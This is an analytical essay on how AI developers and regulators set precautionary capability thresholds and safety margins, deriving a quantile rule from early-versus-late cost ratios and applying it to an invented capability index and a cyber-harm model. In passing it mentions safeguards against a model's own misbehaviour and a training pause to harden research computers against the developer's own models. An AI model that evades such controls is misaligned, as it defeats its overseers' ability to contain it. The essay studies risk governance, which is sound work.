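# Setting precautionary AI capability thresholds when over-caution and under-caution cost different amounts

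## What capability thresholds are and why their safety margins have no agreed size

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which the model's developer, or a law, requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Examples of such abilities are helping a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, or breaking into well-defended computer networks without human direction. Developers test each new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) during training and before release. If the tests suggest that the model has reached a threshold, the developer must add protections before going further.

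Companies began to publish policies of this kind in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with published policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Every policy that METR examined for the first edition of the study, in August 2024, used capability thresholds.

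Nobody knows exactly at what level of ability serious harm begins, and tests measure a model's ability only roughly. Developers therefore try to act somewhat before a model reaches the level that worries them. There is no agreement on how large this safety margin should be. If it is too small, the public is exposed to harm, and if it is too large, useful products are delayed and developers spend money on protections that nobody needs yet.

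### What a threshold sets off

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of danger the company tracks. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse before it offers the model to outside users, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before it uses the model on a large scale inside the company. A model reaches Critical if, among other things, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human intervention. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

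Deployment safeguards limit what users can get out of a model. Developers train it to refuse certain requests, run automated filters over its inputs and outputs, watch accounts for suspicious use, or give the riskiest functions only to people whose identity they have checked. Security protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who has them can remove the safeguards and run a private copy. A pause stops training or release for a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in part of the company's training while the company strengthened its research computers against its own models.

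### Why developers measure capability

The public cares about harm, which depends on more than the model. It also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, what else they need (money, materials, a laboratory), how well the safeguards hold, and how quickly defenders respond. Most of these factors are hard to measure, and the worst outcomes have no track record for estimating how often they would occur. But a developer can test what a model can do before anyone outside the company uses it. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can build capability tests whose results correspond closely to the potential for severe harm.

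Capability is also necessary for severe harm. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to follow each one. It uses these sets as "critical capability levels", its name for capability thresholds. Google reasons that a model below every such level poses an acceptable risk because it lacks the capabilities the harm requires. A model that reaches one may still be safe to release, but Google must then consider other factors, including the strength of the safeguards, the scale of the release and the record of past misuse.

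The substitution is weak because the same capability can add a lot of harm in one year and very little in another. Once several freely available models can do a dangerous thing, one more makes less difference. The risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already make possible is usually called marginal risk. Developers do not agree on the baseline for measuring it. OpenAI compares its biological threshold with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares its misuse thresholds with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for novel chemical and biological weapons. Baselines like these keep a threshold fixed while the available models and tools change, so all three companies take the current market into account at a later step. OpenAI allows itself to lower its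 safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The alternative is to state directly how much risk is too much. In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, then researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, compared the two approaches in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. Their risk thresholds combine a harm with a probability. For example, a company might rule that its model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because risk thresholds refer to the harm people want to avoid,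 but much harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a particular model. They thought that, in the long run, regulators would be better placed than companies to say how much risk is acceptable.

Let R(c) be the risk that a model of capability c would add without stronger safeguards, and let R* be the maximum acceptable risk. The capability threshold then belongs at the level c* where R(c*) = R*. Finding c* requires knowing R, and experts disagree widely about R. Suppose, for illustration, that risk doubles with every step up some scale of capability. Two experts whose risk estimates differ tenfold would then place the threshold a little over three steps apart, even if they accepted the same R*.

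Company policies contain about half of a risk threshold, the severity of the harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document for regulators, uses a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Neither figure comes with a probability above which the company would refuse to proceed, so the step that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung put first is still largely missing.

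### The danger level, the trigger and the margin

The danger level is the true capability at which a model without the stronger safeguards would start to add serious harm. Nobody observes it directly, and a written threshold is in effect a developer's best description of it. The trigger is the test score or other observable result that sets off the response in practice. The safety margin is the distance between the trigger and the best estimate of the danger level.

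A town behind an old levee faces the same problem. Its engineers can only estimate how high the river must rise before the levee fails, and the mayor has to choose the river gauge reading at which to order an evacuation. The height at which the levee would really fail is the danger level, the chosen reading is the trigger, and the gap between the trigger and the engineers' estimate is the margin. If the mayor orders an evacuation and the levee would have held, residents lose a day's wages and spend a night in a sports hall. If the order comes after the levee has begun to fail, some of them drown. The second mistake is worse, but a sensible mayor still would not evacuate the town every time it rained.

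An AI developer acts too early if the trigger goes off while the model is still below the danger level. The company then pays for safeguards it does not yet need, and legitimate users wait longer or have requests refused. If the model passes the danger level before the trigger goes off, the developer acts too late, and people can use or steal the model without the protections its abilities require. A larger margin makes the late error less likely and the early error more likely, and no margin rules out both unless the developer knows the danger level.

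A test may also draw less out of a model than a determined user would with better tools, more attempts or further training. This difference is called the elicitation gap, and because of it OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A safety margin therefore has to allow for uncertainty about both where danger begins and how close the model already is to it.

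### What the current texts say about the margin

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, included a buffer of 6× in effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase, so the buffer was wider than the gap between two rounds of tests. It dropped the figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". From then on, its staff had to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold, without a rule for what counted as sufficient.

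Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, moves further from fixed levels. It keeps the thresholds as descriptions in a table and sets out, for each one, the "strong argument" that a developer should be able to make. For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the argument must show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or by stealing its weights. Anthropic had found lists of required controls too rigid for future models. It offers these arguments as recommendations for the whole industry and does not promise to meet them regardless of what its competitors do. It does promise a risk report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify the risks.

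This approach has some merit, because a fixed margin based on poor science can give false comfort. But it makes any caution part of an overall judgement, so an outsider cannot tell from the policy how far below the danger level the company intends to act. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly in what they consider a good risk assessment.

Google comes closest to describing a margin in the sense used here. Version 3.1 of its framework, of 17 April 2026, has "alert thresholds" set "marginally earlier" than the critical capability levels. They are meant to give warning that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google calls the distance between the two a safety buffer, and says it may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress becomes too fast for the buffer. It can also raise an alert threshold that a model has reached if experts judge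 that the critical level is still distant. If capability rises by g points a month and full assessments are m months apart, the buffer must be at least g × m points, or a model could pass from below the alert threshold to above the critical level between two assessments. Google does not publish g, m or the size of the buffer. This minimum covers only the growth of capability between assessments, and leaves no room for error in where the critical level itself is set.

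OpenAI's main text is still version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI had announced plans to develop the framework further two weeks before 1 September 2026, but it was still applying version 2 on that date, when its *Path to Astra* named the first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The framework uses "indicative thresholds", which are test scores fixed in advance that suggest that a model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. OpenAI commits to taking the uncertainty of its tests into account but gives no rule for doing so.

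The phrase "appropriate safety margins" appears in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to show how it meets Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) describes the older framework as the foundation and the newer one as applying parts of it to legal duties. The newer framework doesn't give a number either, but it does give an example. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This margin concerns probability, whereas Google's concerns distance on a scale of capability. Its size depends on what "rule out" means. A company that acts when there is a one per cent chance that a model has crossed the threshold is far more cautious than one that acts at thirty per cent, but both could say that they act when they cannot rule it out.

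Of these texts, the European one has the most explicit requirement. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers can follow to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. (Anderljung was a vice-chair of one of the working groups.) Under Measure 4.1, signatories must define tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities. They may add estimates of risk to the definition, but do not have to, an arrangement close to the one that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. When signatories judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must incorporate a safety margin that is "appropriate" to it and that takes account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

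- the sources of the risk, for example improvements in capability after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, for example tests that draw too little out of the model, or a poor record of similar assessments in the past;
- the safeguards, which users may circumvent or switch off.

Under Measure 7.2, signatories must also give the EU's AI Office details of their margins before they put a model on the market. Neither measure contains a number or a method for calculating one, and neither does the Code's recital on the precautionary principle. The recital's only conclusion is that developers should extrapolate current trends when they identify risks.

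The list in Measure 4.1 also shows why a single figure would be hard to agree on. A developer could express later improvements in months of progress, and the natural unit for weak testing is points on the test. Unreliable safeguards are a different problem, because starting them sooner gives engineers more time to find the holes but does not by itself make them harder to get round. If the safeguards are simply too weak, the developer needs better ones. A developer has to convert all of this into one distance on one scale, and the Code leaves each company to decide how.

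Even a perfect conversion would settle only how uncertain the developer is. Two companies with identical forecasts and tests could still choose different margins, because they might put different weights on acting too early and acting too late. None of the passages on margins includes guidance on how to weigh one error against the other, though the companies do make similar comparisons elsewhere. Google recommends only moderate security for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, partly because it judges that automated defences may reduce the harm from a theft and that stricter measures would slow innovation too much. For models that could fully automate AI research, it recommends much stronger security and accepts that this may slow innovation substantially. In both cases Google weighs the innovation lost to caution against the harm prevented to decide how strong the response should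 be, but it has published no such comparison for how early the response should begin.

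## The quantile rule: from a cost ratio to a threshold

A developer that can estimate, even roughly, the costs of acting too late and too early can calculate where to set the trigger. The calculation uses a probabilistic forecast of the danger level and the ratio of the two costs.

Let D be the danger level and T the trigger. Each point of capability between them costs a (the early cost) if T is below D, and b (the late cost) if T is above D. The developer chooses T using a predictive distribution for D, a forecast that gives a probability for every possible value instead of one best guess. F(T) is the forecast probability that D lies below T, meaning that danger has already begun when the trigger goes off.

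### Deriving the rule

Suppose the developer has pencilled in a trigger and wonders whether to raise it by one point. If danger has not begun at that level, the higher trigger saves a, because the company does without needless safeguards for one point longer. If danger has begun, the higher trigger adds b of avoidable harm. The expected saving is therefore a × (1 − F(T)), and the expected extra harm is b × F(T). At a very low trigger F(T) is almost zero, so it pays to go higher. As the trigger rises, the saving shrinks and the extra harm grows, and the developer should stop where the two are equal:

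b × F(T) = a × (1 − F(T))

Solving for F(T) gives the quantile rule:

F(T) = a / (a + b) = 1 / (1 + r)

Here r is the cost ratio b/a. A quantile is the value below which a forecast places a given share of the probability. If acting late costs nine times as much per point as acting early, the trigger belongs at the 10 per cent quantile, where there is a one in ten chance that danger has already begun.

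The total expected loss leads to the same place. On a capability scale from 0 to 100 it is

a × ∫ (1 − F(z)) dz, from T to 100, plus b × ∫ F(z) dz, from 0 to T.

The first integral is the average number of points by which safeguards start early, counting a late start as zero, and the second is the average number by which they start late. The slope of the sum with respect to T is b × F(T) − a × (1 − F(T)). F never falls as T rises, so the slope changes from negative to positive only once. The point where it crosses zero has the lowest expected loss on the whole scale.

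If r is 1, the trigger sits at the median of the forecast, the level that D is equally likely to fall above or below. For a symmetrical forecast, the median is also the best estimate, so there is no safety margin, however uncertain the developer is. Uncertainty justifies a margin only when late errors cost more than early ones. If a month of needless safeguards cost more than a month of exposure, the trigger would belong above the median.

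### Newspapers, bank reserves and forecasts

Economists call this the newsvendor problem. A vendor buys papers each morning at 20 cents each and sells them at $2. Each unsold paper costs her 20 cents, and each customer she turns away costs her $1.80 in lost profit, nine times as much. By the argument above, she should buy enough papers to run out on one day in ten. A developer's safety margin is like her stock, and running out is like danger beginning further below the best estimate than the margin allowed for.

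*Operational Research* (2023), a review of that field, traces the problem to an 1888 study by the economist Francis Edgeworth of how much cash a bank should hold to cover withdrawals. Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951) generalised it in *Optimal Inventory Policy*. They had in mind hospitals and government agencies as well as shops, so they could not assume that running out meant only a lost sale. They introduced a "depletion penalty", the amount an organisation would pay to avoid the shortage, and used Richard III's offer of his kingdom for a horse to show how large it could be.

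Some earlier writers on inventories had fixed an acceptable probability of running out. Arrow and colleagues pointed out that any such choice implies a judgement about how bad running out would be. They preferred to state that judgement openly, but they knew that organisations that weren't purely commercial could estimate the penalty only roughly, so they recommended checking the estimate against the probability it implied. The quantile rule allows the same check, because a developer that acts when the probability of danger reaches p behaves as if r were (1 − p)/p. Acting at 1% implies that late months are 99 times as costly as early ones, and acting at 30% implies a ratio of only 2.3.

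Statisticians reached the same rule through forecasting. Granger (2001), in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, a reprint of a 1969 paper, objected that standard forecasting methods treat errors of the same size as equally costly in either direction, which is often untrue in business and economics. Granger suggested adding a constant bias to the forecast, as a safety margin does, and noted that the bias is simple to calculate when the two costs are unequal but each is proportional to the error.

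Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, used unequal penalties to estimate quantiles from data. Penalising points below a fitted line nine times as heavily as points above it leaves roughly a tenth of the points below the line. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, derives the rule in two lines and, like the review of operational research, traces it to Edgeworth.

### An invented example

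An invented index of cyber-attack capability runs from 0 to 100, and frontier models gain about one point on it a month. A developer's forecast for the danger level is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. The developer therefore thinks there are about two chances in three that danger begins somewhere between 60 and 80. Where such a forecast could come from is a separate problem. Given the forecast, the rule produces these triggers:

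| Cost ratio r | Probability that danger has begun | Trigger | Safety margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70.0 | 0 |
| 9 | 10% | 57.2 | 12.8 |
| 19 | 5% | 53.6 | 16.4 |
| 99 | 1% | 46.7 | 23.3 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 39.1 | 30.9 |

With a ratio of 9, the safeguards in this invented case start too early nine times out of ten, by an average of 14.8 points. In the tenth case they start too late, by an average of 4.7 points. The developer will almost certainly look over-cautious afterwards, and critics could correctly say that the safeguards came more than a year before anybody needed them. The policy is still a good one given the information available at the time, because its expected loss is about 17.5 times the cost of starting one point too early, compared with about 40 times for a trigger at the best estimate of 70.

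The margin grows much more slowly than the cost ratio. Raising the ratio from 9 to 99 lowers the trigger by 10.4 points, and raising it again to 999 lowers the trigger by another 7.6. The margin is also proportional to the standard deviation. If better evidence halved the standard deviation to 5, the margin at a ratio of 99 would fall from 23.3 points to 11.6, which is less than the developer now needs at a ratio of 9. For a developer who wants a smaller margin, research that narrows the forecast may work better than arguing about costs.

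Because the invented index gains a point a month, the cost per point is also a cost per month, which we can try to estimate even though nobody can say directly what a point costs. The early cost is the cost of a month of needless safeguards, and the late cost is the avoidable harm expected from a month without necessary ones. If progress doubled to two points a month, both costs per point would halve and their ratio would stay the same. The trigger would remain at 57.2 for a ratio of 9, but the margin of 12.8 points would last only 6.4 months.

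Progress may also speed up, so that the index passes through the points near 70 faster than those near 50. The rule still applies. *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (2025) gives the quantile as the best choice whenever both costs are proportional to distance on some increasing rescaling of the original scale. Calendar time is such a rescaling of the index as long as capability keeps rising. The rule does require the cost ratio to stay constant over the whole range. If the ratio changes with capability, the developer has to compare F(z) with 1/(1 + r) separately at each level z, using that level's ratio.

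### Deciding about one finished model

A developer often faces a narrower choice. A model is ready, and the company must decide whether to release it with the stronger safeguards or without them. Let p be the probability that this model is above the danger level, C the total cost of the safeguards if they turn out to be needless, and L the total avoidable loss if they turn out to be missing. With safeguards, the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × C. Without them, it is p × L. The company should add the safeguards when the second is larger, which means when

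p > C / (C + L)

Weather forecasters have used a rule like this, called the cost-loss model, for decades. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces its history to the early twentieth century and describes a user who can pay a fixed amount for protection, such as gritting a road before a possible frost. The user should pay whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent.

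Richardson's fraction looks different because his loss is a gross figure, before subtracting the cost of protection. A council that grits a road pays for the grit whether or not the road freezes, so when it does freeze, gritting saves the council the damage avoided minus the cost of the grit. If protection costs 1 and prevents a loss of 10, Richardson's fraction is 1/10. The net avoidable loss L is 10 − 1 = 9, so C/(C + L) = 1/(1 + 9), which is also 1/10.

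The ratios that Richardson collected from earlier studies give some idea of how cautious people are about ordinary risks. Protection cost 12.5 per cent of the potential loss in winter road-gritting, 3 per cent in raisin drying and between 2 and 5 per cent for orchard owners. As defined here, the corresponding cost ratios are 7, about 32, and between 19 and 49. A raisin grower with these costs should cover the fruit even when the chance of rain is only 3 per cent, although at that probability the protection will usually turn out to be unnecessary.

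Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the equivalent threshold for programs that sort cases into two classes. He stressed that it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because letting a fraud through costs much more than annoying a customer. Elkan also warned against measuring costs from different baselines, and found that mistake in the cost table supplied with a dataset of German loan applicants.

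AI safeguards rarely prevent all of the harm, so a company can easily set its threshold too low by counting harm that they would not prevent. Suppose that safeguards cost 1, that the harm without them would be 10, and that they would prevent half of it. The net avoidable loss is then 5 − 1 = 4, and the company should act at a probability of 20 per cent. A company that counted the full harm of 10 would act at about 9 per cent. Weak safeguards therefore justify a higher threshold under this rule, which compares only using these safeguards with not using them. If neither option is acceptable, the company should consider a third, such as not releasing the model.

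The rule for one model and the rule for a trigger agree because setting a trigger means deciding, at every level z on the index, whether the safeguards are on or off. If they are on and danger has not begun, the developer loses a at that level, and if they are off and danger has begun, it loses b. The best choice at each level is to have them on if F(z) is greater than a/(a + b). Because F(z) rises with z, the best choice changes from off to on only once, at the trigger.

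*What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026), a paper on stocking decisions, contains a proof along these lines. In the notation used here, the total expected loss equals a term that does not depend on the trigger, plus (a + b) times the sum, over all levels up to T, of F(z) − a/(a + b). Each level lowers the total if this difference is negative and raises it if positive. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) makes the same connection for weather by extending the cost-loss model from a choice of whether to protect to a choice of how much protection to buy. The best amount is again a quantile fixed by the user's cost-loss ratio.

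In the invented example, suppose a finished model stands at 60 on the index and the company will replace it after three months. C is then 3a and L is 3b, so with a ratio of 9 the company should apply the safeguards once the probability of danger reaches 10 per cent. The forecast gives a 15.9 per cent chance that danger begins below 60, so the model needs them. For a model at 55 the chance is 6.7 per cent, so the safeguards are not needed. The answer changes at 57.2, which is also the trigger given by the quantile rule.

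For an unusual model, the probability at which a company should hold back can differ from the 1/(1 + r) that applies to its ordinary releases. If the company publishes a model's weights, it cannot add safeguards later, so L has to include the harm from every copy for as long as people use it. The probability at which it should hold back may then be much lower.

### When harm does not build up steadily

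The quantile rule assumes that every late month adds the same expected harm, b. This is a fair approximation for rare catastrophes, because expected harm can build up steadily even though the actual harm seems to come suddenly after a long period in which nothing happens. If each month without safeguards brings a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe, the chance over ten months is 4.9 per cent, almost ten times the chance over one. The approximation is poor for disasters that follow quickly once a model is dangerous. At 20 per cent a month, the chance over ten months would be 89 per cent, and most of the expected harm would come in the first few months.

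Harm could also accelerate, because each new model is further above the danger level than the last. *A new generalized newsvendor model with random demand* (2020) addresses a similar concern about inventory shortages by replacing the usual proportional losses with losses that grow as a power of the error. The quantile rule keeps its form if b stands for the average cost of one more point of delay in the cases where danger has already begun. If, in the invented example, the cost of one more point of delay starts at zero and rises by 10a with every point past the danger level, the best trigger is 50.5. There is a 2.6 per cent chance that danger has begun by that point, and if it has, it began 3.8 points earlier on average. One more point of delay would therefore cost about 38a on average in those cases, and a constant cost ratio of 38 gives the same trigger. The average depends on the trigger,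 so the developer has to find the two together, by trial and error or by computer.

The opposite case is a single loss that does not grow with time. Suppose that thieves copy a model's weights as soon as it passes the danger level, and that the copy does all the damage it will ever do regardless of when the company improves its security. The late error then costs a fixed amount L, however long it lasts. Raising the trigger by one point still saves a with probability 1 − F(T). The added risk is now L multiplied by the probability that danger begins within that very point, which is f(T), the height of the forecast's probability curve at T. The best trigger satisfies

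f(T) / (1 − F(T)) = a / L

The left-hand side is the chance that danger begins at the next point, given that it has not begun yet. With L equal to 1,000a, the invented forecast gives a trigger of about 42.8, where the probability that danger has already begun is 0.33 per cent. Arrow and colleagues obtained nearly the same figure, 0.3 per cent, for the acceptable probability of running out of stock when demand is roughly normal and the fixed penalty is 100 times the marginal cost of stock. The penalties are comparable because 1,000a is 100 times the cost of triggering one standard deviation early, which is ten points here. Their condition has no 1 − F(T) term because a shop pays for its whole stock whether or not the goods sell, but this makes little difference when F(T) is so small.

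The 1,000 in this case measures the loss in months of early cost. It is not a cost ratio like r, which compares one month with another. Putting 1,000 into the quantile rule by mistake would move the trigger from 42.8 to about 39. The single loss of 1,000a gives the same trigger as a steady cost ratio of about 300. A single loss justifies a margin only if it is fairly large. In the invented example, the trigger falls below the best estimate of 70 only if L is more than about 12.5 months of early cost.

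Real cases probably combine the two patterns, with some harm at the moment of crossing and more in each month that follows. Arrow and colleagues allowed for both in one equation, and the version for a capability threshold is

a × (1 − F(T)) = b × F(T) + L × f(T)

In the invented example, a cost ratio of 9 alone gives a trigger of 57.2, and a single loss of 100a alone gives 53.1. Together they give 51.3, so adding the second kind of harm lowers the trigger, but by much less than the sum of the two separate margins.

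All of these versions minimise an average, but a developer or a government may care more about avoiding the worst outcomes. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) studies this in the cost-loss model. In its example, a hazard occurs on one day in thirty, protection costs a tenth of the loss, and the warning system's sensitivity can be adjusted but its quality is fixed. Average losses were lowest when the system raised false alarms on 8 per cent of safe days, but losses in an unusually bad month were lowest when it did so on 23 per cent.

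A developer can accommodate such a preference within the quantile rule by counting very large losses at more than their money value. Arrow and colleagues relied on the same idea. Under the standard theory of rational choice, one can assign numbers to outcomes so that the preferred gamble always has the highest average. The late cost b then includes an allowance for how much worse a catastrophe is than many small losses with the same total. This makes b harder to estimate and easier to dispute, but it keeps the disagreement about values in the cost ratio, where others can see it.

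### The shape of the forecast's lower tail

Koenker describes quantiles as local, meaning that moving probability around on either side of a quantile does not change the quantile, provided none crosses over. In the invented example with a ratio of 99, the trigger therefore depends only on where the lowest one per cent of the forecast ends. If two experts disagree about whether danger is more likely to begin at 75 or at 90, their disagreement does not affect the trigger unless it changes how much probability lies below about 47.

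That makes the shape of the lower tail very important, and a normal distribution has thin tails. Under it, the chance that the danger level is three or more standard deviations below the mean is only 1 in 740. Student's t distribution is a common alternative with a similar hump in the middle and fatter tails. Its degrees of freedom control how fat the tails are. With 3 degrees of freedom, it describes, for instance, a forecast from only four observations of a normal quantity whose mean and spread are both unknown. According to the University of York's *Student's t Percentage Points*, its quantiles at 5, 1 and 0.1 per cent then lie 2.35, 4.54 and 10.2 units below the centre. The normal distribution's lie 1.64, 2.33 and 3.09 units below.

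If one unit equals 10 points on the invented index, the normal forecast gives a 50% chance that danger begins between 63.3 and 76.7, and the t forecast gives the same chance for 62.4 to 77.7. Few experts could say which of these middle ranges fits their opinion better. Yet at a cost ratio of 99, the normal forecast gives a trigger of 46.7 and the t forecast one of 24.6, which is 22 months earlier.

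Part of that gap comes from the t forecast's greater overall spread. The standard deviation of this t distribution is 1.73 times its scale, so a scale of 10 points gives a standard deviation of 17.3 points. The last column of the table uses a narrower t forecast whose standard deviation is also 10 points.

| Cost ratio r | Normal, standard deviation 10 | Student's t, scale 10 | Student's t, standard deviation 10 |
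|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 57.2 | 53.6 | 60.5 |
| 19 | 53.6 | 46.5 | 56.4 |
| 99 | 46.7 | 24.6 | 43.8 |
| 999 | 39.1 | below 0 | 11.0 |

With equal standard deviations, the fat-tailed forecast gives a later trigger than the normal one at cost ratios of 9 and 19, and an earlier one at 99 and 999. The fat-tailed forecast puts more probability very far from the centre, so it has to put less at moderate distances to keep the same standard deviation. Fat tails therefore reliably call for more caution only when the cost ratio is high. At moderate ratios, whether they do depends on what the forecaster holds fixed when comparing the two shapes.

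At very high cost ratios, the shape of the forecast distribution can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Each tenfold increase in the ratio adds fewer points to the margin than the one before under the normal forecast, but roughly doubles the margin far out in the tail of this t distribution. With a scale of 10 and a ratio of 999, the t forecast puts the trigger below zero, so every model on the index would need the stronger safeguards, including models that no expert considers dangerous. The trigger is less sensitive to the tail with a single loss than with a steady cost ratio of similar size. With L equal to 1,000a, switching from the normal forecast to the t forecast with a scale of 10 lowers the trigger from 42.8 to about 31.

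## Forecasting the capability level at which danger begins

The quantile rule needs a probability for every possible danger level. To get these probabilities, forecasters can estimate how much harm a model would add at different capability levels, decide how much added harm counts as serious, and find the capability level at which the estimate passes that limit. Because the harm estimates are uncertain, the level at which danger begins is uncertain too.

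### From added harm to a danger level

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, describes the procedure. Modellers choose scenarios that combine an attacker, a target and a method, such as a criminal gang locking a company's files and demanding a ransom. For each scenario they estimate the number of attempts per year (N), the probability that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm per success (h). The expected annual harm is N × P × h.

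The modellers first estimate each quantity for a world without AI assistance, using incident records where these exist. For each quantity, they then pick a relevant test of AI capability and ask experts how the quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve the test's tasks up to a given difficulty. Experts answer for about five difficulty levels, and the modellers interpolate between them. They then subtract the harm in the world without AI assistance to get a curve of added harm against capability.

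The experts give ranges, so the modellers run the calculation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. Each run produces a slightly different curve, which crosses the chosen limit at a different point. Together, the crossing points form the predictive distribution for the danger level. As long as added harm rises with capability, F(T) is the share of runs in which the added harm at T is over the limit.

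The invented forecast, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, could have come from such a model. Suppose that added harm doubles every five points on the invented index and that the best estimate of added harm reaches the limit at 70. Suppose also that the experts' uncertainty about the harm at any given level has a standard deviation of two doublings, or a factor of four. Two doublings take ten points, so the standard deviation of the danger level is 10. If harm doubled every two points instead, the same uncertainty would give a standard deviation of only 4. If harm rises steeply, then, experts can disagree widely about harm and still roughly agree on the danger level.

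### A cyber model with numbers in it

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to cyberattacks. It started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It divided this cost among ten types of attack, from bulk phishing to the compromise of national systems, and estimated what would happen if anyone could use Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of April 2026.

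In the model, attackers without AI make 50,000 ransomware attempts a year against large companies. Half succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. With Mythos Preview, attackers make 10 per cent more attempts and 60 per cent of the extra ones succeed, which adds $12 billion (5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million). Over all ten types, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year. The authors compared this with a limit of $1 billion, borrowed from a Californian law, but acknowledged that the law applies the figure to a single incident, not a year's total.

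The 60 per cent comes from a test in which a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps but finished none of its ten attempts. In April, GPT-5.5 finished two out of ten. Mythos Preview finished six out of ten, up from three in an earlier evaluation.

Anterola and colleagues proposed a series of thresholds for the whole industry, the lowest of which is any completion of this test. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model had completed the attack within 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). No model had done so before 2026, and they thought a change from never to sometimes would be harder to dispute than a particular percentage. To guard against a lucky run, they required the lower confidence bound on the completion rate to be above zero. With their method, however,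 a single completion is always enough to meet this requirement; one success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower bound of 0.25 per cent. Two models had passed the lowest threshold three months before the paper appeared. The higher thresholds are for models that discover software flaws on their own and models that break into well-defended targets from start to finish.

The lowest rung is a usable tripwire, but with a limit of $1 billion, the paper's own harm model would put the danger level somewhere below it. Anterola and colleagues calculated that even a model that never completes the test would add about $49.9 billion a year in harm, fifty times the limit, mostly through phishing, email fraud, simple malware and ransomware against small firms. The test score affects only the estimate for attacks on large companies, which account for $18 billion of the total for Mythos Preview and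 $6 billion for GPT-5.5. Below the rung, the harm model therefore gives the same estimate for different levels of capability, so it can't be used to locate the danger level more precisely. Anterola and colleagues wrote that the rung is based on the observed jump in completions and would stand even if the dollar figures changed.

The $500 billion and the test results come from outside sources, but most of the figures are the authors' own guesses. They chose amounts for the ten types that added up to the total, and they supplied the number of attempts, most of the success rates and the effect of different kinds of release. For instance, they assumed that restricting a model to vetted customers would leave between 0.1 and 9 per cent of the exposure that public access creates, depending on the attacker. On that assumption, the added harm falls to $0.32 billion, which is below the limit. They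 presented this result as a target for auditors to check. Their only firm claim was that the added harm from public access exceeds $1 billion across the whole range of cybercrime estimates.

Changing one estimate can move the danger level a long way. Besides the 60 per cent from the test, the paper contains a second estimate of the same success rate, 8.4 per cent, which is about a seventh of the test result. This second figure is the product of the chances of getting through each phase of an attack, taken from a ransomware scenario by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Using it would cut the added harm from attacks on large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. Anterola and colleagues did not resolve the discrepancy. On the invented index, where harm doubles every five points, a sevenfold difference in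 harm moves the danger level by 14 points, more than the safety margin at a cost ratio of 9.

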